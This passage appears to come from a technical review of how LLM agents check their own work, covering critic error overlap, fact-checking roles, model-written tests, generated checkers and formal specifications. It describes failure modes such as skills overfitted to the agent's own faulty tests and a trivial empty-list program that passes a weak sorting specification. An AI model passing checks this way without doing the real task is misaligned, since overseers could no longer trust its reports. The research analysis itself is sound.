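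In their study of critics, Peng and colleagues reached the more hopeful conclusion that errors depend more on the individual judge than on how difficult the criterion is. They collected 2,458 cases in which people had decided whether a research report or a coding agent's work met a given criterion, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 judge the same cases. On average, the judges' sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding.

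### Four measures of the same pair

The same pair of models can have an overlap of 16% or 21% and an agreement of 60%. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 four-option questions and get 100 wrong. They are both wrong on 30 questions, and on 18 of those they choose the same wrong option.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer when both are wrong | 18 of 30 | 60% | 33% |
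| Overlap of the two sets of errors | 30 of 170 | 18% | 5% |
| Error consistency | adjusted agreement on right or wrong | 0.22 | 0 |
| CAPA, if each model is certain of its choice | adjusted agreement on the answer | 0.19 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues' figure leaves out every question that only one model gets wrong, so it doesn't show how often a second model would have been right. The overlap includes those questions but doesn't measure whether two wrong answers match. *Error consistency*, the simpler measure that CAPA extends, compares only whether each answer is right or wrong. Results also depend on the type of question. On a yes-or-no criterion like those used by Peng and colleagues, two wrong verdicts always match, so Kim and colleagues' figure would be 100% for any pair of judges.

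The last column also matters, because an overlap that looks small may still be well above chance. Peng and colleagues don't state how they calculated their overlap figures. If overlap is the share of all errors that two judges have in common, as in the table, independent judges with their approximate error rates would overlap by about 4% on research reports and 7% on coding, and the actual figures are three or four times as high. If it is the share of one judge's errors that another also made, chance would give about 7% and 13%, and the actual figures are still higher. The three judges erred in different places most of the time, but the result doesn't show that their errors were independent.

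The false-acceptance rate matters most for a self-graded loop, and none of these measures gives it directly. In the example, a critic that solved each question itself and compared answers would accept 18 of the executor's 100 wrong answers and reject 70 of the 900 right ones. About 2% of the accepted work would be wrong, instead of 10% with no critic, so even a pair with 60% agreement between wrong answers could be useful. But most critics read the executor's answer before deciding, and may be swayed by it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) points out that both Kim's and Goel's groups compared models answering independently, and that Goel and colleagues did not test the case of an executor and a critic.

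### A second family on fixed evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues came closer to that case. They took 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. For each claim, they gave every model the same evidence, mixed with passages about other claims, and the models couldn't search for more. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence".

In the simplest arrangement, one model read the evidence and gave a verdict. The alternative split the work between several roles. An advocate and a challenger each picked quotations they thought supported or refuted the claim, and a program checked that the quotations were real. An auditor then read each quotation without being told which side it was meant to help. The program either combined the auditor's findings into a verdict, which replaced the single judge's, or abstained.

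An auditor from another model family did not share fewer errors with the judge, contrary to what Pavlíček and colleagues had predicted before the experiment. With Qwen 27B as the judge, error consistency was 0.43 when the auditor was also Qwen 27B and 0.54 when it was Google's Gemma 31B. Among claims that the judge got wrong and the auditing procedure decided, the Qwen auditor was wrong on 24 of 52 and the Gemma auditor on 32 of 59. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no sign that using a second family helped.

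The single judges' verdicts suggest why. Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B had an error consistency of 0.78, compared with 0.52 for the 27B and 9B versions of Qwen. When Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of 124 claims. Much of this agreement seems to come from shared caution rather than a lack of knowledge. One claim named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but didn't name the men. Qwen 9B accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the two larger models answered that there wasn't enough information. Qwen 27B gave that answer for 59 of the 105 supported claims.

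Pavlíček and colleagues also observed that the extra roles helped most when their errors differed most from the judge's.

| Judge, also used for advocate and challenger | Auditor | Error consistency with the judge | Judge alone, right out of 300 | With replacement | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | 0.65 | 186 | 195 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | 0.56 | 186 | 197 | 3.7 |
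| Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B | 0.54 | 156 | 177 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 27B (with Nemotron 30B as challenger) | Gemma 31B | 0.49 | 156 | 176 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | 0.43 | 156 | 176 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 9B | 0.34 | 156 | 186 | 10.0 |

The gain was 10.0 points at a consistency of 0.34 and 3.0 points at 0.65. Pavlíček and colleagues call this "an observation and not a law", and caution is justified because the two arrangements with the smallest gains used the 9B judge, which was right on 30 more claims to begin with and so had less room to improve. Among the four arrangements that used the 27B judge, three had almost the same gain even though their consistency ranged from 0.43 to 0.54. The fourth, which used the 9B auditor, gained more, but that may be because Qwen 9B was the best single judge in the experiment.

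Qwen 9B working alone was right on 186 claims, as many as the arrangement with the largest gain, and took much less time. The best total was 197, and a majority vote of five Qwen 9B runs got 196.

These results come from 300 claims and one run of each arrangement. Differences below roughly five to eight points could be chance, depending on the comparison, and the 95% interval for the largest gain (6 to 14 points) just meets the interval for the smallest (0 to 6). The models ran in compressed form without extended reasoning. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the instructions using Qwen 9B, which may partly explain why that model beat larger ones.

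The auditor clearly mattered more than the advocate and challenger. Two arrangements with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims. When only the auditor changed, from one Qwen size to the other, the figure was 72% to 75%. If a developer can use a different model in only one role, the critic is probably the best one to change. It would be better to choose that model by testing its verdicts on similar work than by its size or maker.

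A different critic can also catch an error shared by the other roles when none of them has the right evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues repeated part of the experiment but supplied only passages about other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. With Qwen 9B in every role, the advocate and challenger both quoted that passage as refuting the claim, and the auditor agreed. When Qwen 27B audited the same quotation, it found that the passage neither supported nor refuted the claim, so the procedure abstained. Over all 300 claims, the larger auditor reduced verdicts reached without the proper evidence from 38 to 25.

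## Tests, specifications and proofs written by the model

A critic can write a test for a computer to run instead of giving an opinion. The result then doesn't depend on whether the model wrote the program or how confidently the program is explained. But the model still chooses what to test and what result to expect. In the payroll example, a model with no information about the new public holiday will write a test that counts it as a working day. That test will pass a program with the same mistake and fail a correct one.

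### How OpenSkill tests its own skills

In *OpenSkill*, an agent gets a task's instructions and files and writes skills for it. Each task also has hidden tests written by people, which the researchers use at the end to check whether the skills work. Until then, the agent relies on its own tests. In the main experiments, the same model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, wrote both the agent's skills and its tests.

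The agent uses Google's Gemini models to search the web twice. One search collects background for the skill, such as how to use a software library. The other looks for facts that a test could check, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or a worked example with a published answer. A new session of the main model then writes the tests. It sees the instructions, the files, these facts and the executor's output, but not the executor's code or conversation. If a test fails, the executor gets a list of failures and revises the skill, up to three times. If the failure seems to come from a missing fact, the agent searches the web again.

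The new session removes one source of shared error, the shared conversation, and the searches can address another by supplying knowledge that the model lacks in every role. Multi-Agent Evolve's critic had no program to run and no way to look things up.

### 25 false acceptances in 84 tasks

The researchers compared the model's tests with the hidden ones on 84 tasks from SkillsBench. The two disagreed on 33.

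| | Passed the hidden tests | Failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the model's tests | 33 | 25 |
| Failed the model's tests | 8 | 18 |

The model's tests accepted 80% of the correct work (33 of 41) and 58% of the incorrect work (25 of 43). As a filter for a skill library, they helped little, reducing the share of incorrect work only from 51% to 43%.

In 23 of the 25 false acceptances, the work passed some of the hidden tests. In 12 of these, it passed 81% on average but missed a few edge cases. In the other 11, it passed about half, and the output had the right form but the wrong content, such as a well-formed data file with incorrect numbers. In the last two false acceptances, a search for similar chemicals and a code translation, the work passed none of the hidden tests. *OpenSkill* attributes these two to the test writer's lack of the necessary knowledge. The same gap could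 also explain some of the wrong numbers, but the published categories don't separate a gap in knowledge from a careless test.

Three of the eight false rejections came from one or two tests that were too strict. In the other five, the tests failed to run, mostly on unusual tasks such as repairing a build system.

A further comparison suggests that the model usually tested the right things. On 15 tasks, its tests covered the purpose of 120 of the 135 hidden tests, according to Opus 4.6. But a test can have the right purpose and still have the wrong expected answer. For example, a test that checks the payroll program's total is useless if the model worked out the expected total without the holiday. The model also wrote several times as many tests as people had, and most of the extra tests checked format, data types and limits.

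These counts may not give the exact false-acceptance rate of the tests. The model's tests judged output from the session that wrote the skill, while the hidden tests judged new runs that used it, so some disagreements may come from differences between runs. According to an appendix, the test writer could also receive a single pass-or-fail result from the hidden tests when the system asked it for deeper tests, which would have given it a little outside help. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in the same appendix that the system never ran the hidden tests while building skills.

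The skills were still useful. Opus 4.6 passed 25.5% of SkillsBench without skills, 43.6% with OpenSkill's skills and 44.5% with skills written by people. A weak filter can contribute to this gain because the list of failures helps the executor repair its work, even if passing the filter is weak evidence that the work is correct. But the web searches probably contributed too, and the researchers separated the two effects only on SocialMaze, a test of social reasoning.

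| Version, with Opus 4.6 | SocialMaze score |
|---|---|
| No skills at all | 81.6% |
| Skills written without searches or tests | 74.5% |
| With searches only | 80.6% |
| With tests only | 80.8% |
| With both | 82.7% |

Unchecked skills lowered the agent's score by 7.1 points compared with having no skills. The tests alone raised it by 6.3 points, so the agent still scored slightly lower than it did with no skills.

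### Generated tests that reject correct work

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found mainly the opposite mistake. They had a model write a checking program for each task before anyone had attempted it. The model was given the instructions and starting files but no solution. They then ran each program on attempts that the benchmark's official tests had already judged, excluding cases where those tests were demonstrably wrong.

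On 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Veritas's programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. They rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of those that Zhang and colleagues had cut short or corrupted. The official tests erred more often by accepting faulty work. On six of the 33 tasks, they accepted an altered output that broke one of the task's requirements. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the hand-written checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a correct patch with one section missing. So tests written by people are also an imperfect outside check.

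Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a task only if its official tests accepted the reference solution, so the official tests could not contain the most common error in the generated tests.

Veritas's result probably differs from OpenSkill's partly because OpenSkill's executor revised its work after seeing which tests it had failed, so the final work fitted the tests. Veritas's programs checked work that nobody had adjusted to them. Veritas's wrong attempts, such as an empty file or a number multiplied by 1.1, were also probably easier to catch than the plausible mistakes by a real agent that OpenSkill's tests had to find. The 89% figure may therefore be too high for a self-graded loop.

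### What Veritas adds to the instructions

Veritas is an ordinary coding agent with three additions to its instructions.

The *evidence header* lists what the checking program can access when it runs. It instructs the model to leave a requirement unchecked if nothing on the list can show whether the work meets it. If a database can settle the matter, it overrides anything said in the conversation. In one banking task, an agent asked for a customer's date of birth but didn't record that it had verified her identity. A checking program written without the header accepted the date in the conversation as proof. Veritas's program required the database record and rejected the attempt.

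The *domain rules* are a library of 19,603 requirements in finance, law, banking and air travel that a task may not spell out. The model searches the library and uses only what applies. In an airline task, a customer with silver status asked for all her free baggage. Claude Code, a coding agent, had to write a check without seeing the airline's policy. On its own, it found that no existing basic-economy booking included a bag, concluded that the allowance was zero, and wrote a program that rejected the correct booking of one bag. With the additions, it found a rule from another task that gave silver members two free bags in ordinary economy, and guessed correctly that basic economy allowed one. The library supplied part of the missing policy, but people had written that rule for the same benchmark, so an agent in a new field would have no such library.

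The nine *authoring principles* are general advice to the model on writing tests. They include judging results rather than methods, failing an attempt that does nothing, using the loosest comparison that still separates correct work from incorrect work, and confirming that the finished program loads.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each addition contributed on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. They measured agreement with the official verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counted a missing verdict as a mistake.

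| Instructions | Agreement with official verdicts |
|---|---|
| All three additions | 0.787 |
| Without the evidence header | 0.726 |
| Without the domain rules | 0.472 |
| Without the authoring principles | 0.250 |
| None of the additions | 0.563 |

The model did worse with only the header and the rules added than with nothing added. Given more requirements, it wrote more checks, and those checks rejected more correct work. The effect of the header is less certain, since two runs of the same setup could differ by 0.04 to 0.08. Veritas's lead over the best of seven ordinary coding agents on the four benchmarks with official tests was also about that size. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's own Codex agent did better than Veritas on all three of these benchmarks where the two could be compared.

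### When the test contains its own answer

Two of the published examples show different ways to write a test when the model doesn't know the answer.

In one task, an agent had to write a program that finds damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The starting files included a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. The check written without Veritas's additions tested only whether the answer was a point on the plate, so it accepted the placeholder. Veritas's check simulated damage at three points and required the program to find each one. The correct answers were known because the model had chosen the points, but the test still relied on the model's assumptions about how damage changes a signal.

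Another task was to identify which positions in six proteins carried an unnamed feature. Two coding agents wrote checks that contained their own guesses at the full answer. Both guesses were wrong, so the checks rejected the correct solution. Veritas checked only that each position was valid and held cysteine, the amino acid that all the examples shared. Zhang and colleagues count this check as a success because it accepted the correct answer and rejected the damaged files.

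Neither kind of check here would be much use in a self-graded loop. The strict check would accept a wrong answer if the executor made the same wrong guess as the test writer. The loose check would accept any well-formed list of cysteines, including most plausible wrong answers. The experiment didn't test for this failure, because none of its wrong attempts was a complete, genuine prediction. Zhang and colleagues have not yet used their generated checks inside a loop that improves an agent.

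### Proofs of a specification

A test tries a limited number of inputs, so a program can pass and still fail on others. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs instead. The proposer writes a *formal specification*, a mathematical statement of which inputs a program may receive and what must be true of its output. The executor writes a program in Rust and any steps needed to prove that it meets the specification. Verus, a proof checker, accepts the program only if the proof holds for every permitted input. Accepted programs become training data for the executor.

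A shared misconception can't make Verus accept a program that breaks its specification. Verus may reject a correct program because it can't complete the proof, but Wilf and colleagues train only on accepted programs, so a false rejection loses a training example without teaching the model that the program was wrong.

The specification itself can still be wrong. Suppose the proposer wants a program that sorts a list but only requires the result *r* to be in order:

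$$r_i \le r_j \quad \text{for all } i < j$$

An empty list meets this condition because it has no two elements that could be out of order. A program that always returns an empty list therefore has a valid proof. The table shows which outputs for the input [3, 1, 2] would pass each of three versions of the specification.

| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same elements |
|---|---|---|---|
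| [1, 2, 3] | passes | passes | passes |
| [ ] | passes | fails | fails |
| [7, 7, 7] | passes | passes | fails |

Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out the empty list but not a list of three sevens. The specification has to require each value to appear as often in the output as in the input.

Wilf and colleagues use sorting to illustrate the advantage of proofs over tests. As their caption describes it, the specification requires only a sorted result, so a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. That program would fail the first of the three simple tests printed alongside, which checks that sorting [1, 2, 3] returns the same list. A few concrete examples can therefore catch a mistake that a proof covering every input would miss.

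### Safeguards and results in Propose, Solve, Verify

Wilf and colleagues remove duplicate specifications and have Verus check that each remaining one is valid before any attempt to solve it. On average, only 47.7% pass. This saves a lot of computing time, but the filter can't catch a specification that doesn't require the elements of a list to be preserved, because such a specification is still valid.

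Specifications that require too little are a bigger concern than those no program can meet, which do little harm because they never produce an accepted program. The proposer's specifications probably resemble sensible ones, because it is shown 12 existing problems each time and the process starts from problems that people originally wrote. It is also shown how often the executor solved each example and has to write problems of varying difficulty, which may limit the number of trivial ones. However, none of these steps directly checks whether a specification matches its intended meaning.

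The training worked well. The table gives the share of problems that a three-billion-parameter model solved on its first attempt. MBPP and HumanEval are sets of programming problems not used in the training.

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples (AlphaVerus) | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Training on the original problems | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Training on proposed problems too | 25.3% | 16.2% |
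| The same, but without checking solutions | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Without the proof checker, the extra problems brought no clear benefit over the original ones. This is good evidence that a reliable check matters, but it doesn't show how much better a proof is than a model's opinion, because the comparison removed checking altogether.

The results also can't show whether the proposed specifications were good. The benchmarks give the model a specification and use Verus to check whether its program meets that specification, so they test the same skill as the training. A careless sorting specification is just an easy exercise for practising that skill. It would do more damage in a skill library, where a program stored as "sort" could delete a user's data and still have a valid proof.

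### One specification in two languages

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, tried to catch bad specifications without asking a person. They first had a model translate a task description from ordinary English into logic.

One task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications for this task, and five were correct. Eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position existed. For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], they would accept −1 as well as the correct answer, 1. A vote would choose this wrong version because it was the most common.

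Dai and colleagues therefore make the model express the task in two ways. They take ten of its first attempts, cut them into pieces, and use the pieces to build two small formal languages. A program chooses the cuts so that each attempt has a different structure in the two languages. For example, one language might have a single symbol for "if *p*, then", while the other has separate symbols for *p* and for "if … then". The model writes ten specifications in each language, and a solver looks for pairs, one from each language, that it can prove equivalent. The method accepts only specifications that belong to such a pair.

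The idea is that a model has to think through the task again to express it with different building blocks, so it is less likely to repeat a mistake. Dai and colleagues compared the method with direct generation, voting, and translating each specification into English and back. It raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench over the best alternative. They also checked how many faulty programs the accepted specifications would catch, counting only specifications that allowed all the known right answers.

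| Faulty programs rejected | Best alternative | Two languages |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 78.3% | 96.2% |

On LiveCodeBench, the share of faulty programs that got through fell from 21.7% to 3.8%. This is a large improvement for a method that uses one model and no outside knowledge. A specification counted as "correct" if it agreed with the available examples and rejected the faulty programs, so some "correct" specifications may still contain mistakes that neither the examples nor the programs exposed.

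The versions in both languages also come from the same model's attempts. In the example above, the model could build on some attempts that were right and others that contained useful pieces. If it misunderstands the task every time, it can write the same misunderstanding in both languages, and the solver will correctly prove that the two versions match. A payroll specification that leaves out the new holiday would pass this way. But when the English description is ambiguous, the two versions may disagree, which gives a person a reason to clarify the description.

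### When more checks don't help

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviews 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time. It finds repeated evidence that checking skills before storing them and repairing them later both matter. It also finds that the quality of the check affects how well agents learn when they train with skills. The evidence is hard to combine because the papers use different models and tests, and many report only the agent's final performance without tracking what happened to the library.

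A check's label can also be misleading. Li's overview lists Voyager's check as a "unit test", meaning a small program that tests one piece of code, but Voyager relied on GPT-4's opinion of the game's final state, which is a much weaker reason to store a program.

Even proper tests can do harm in large numbers. Suppose each test wrongly rejects 3% of correct programs, independently of the others, and a program must pass all of them. With 20 tests, only 54% of correct programs pass. If the same false alarms affect wrong programs equally often, the library shrinks but its share of correct programs doesn't rise. If the tests contain a misconception, as the check that expected no free baggage did, they make the library worse by rejecting correct programs and accepting those with the same mistake.

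Repeated revision has a similar problem. In *OpenSkill*, the SocialMaze score was 82.7% when the executor could revise its skills for up to three rounds, 79.9% with up to five and 78.0% with up to ten. With no skills, the agent scored 81.6%, which is higher than the five-round and ten-round results. *OpenSkill* suggests that the skills became too closely fitted to the model's own tests. The differences are small enough that chance may have played a part, but a decline with more rounds makes sense because each round gives the executor another opportunity to satisfy a faulty test.

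A few tests that don't rely on the model's assumptions, such as a comparison with past payroll records, would probably be more useful than many tests that do.
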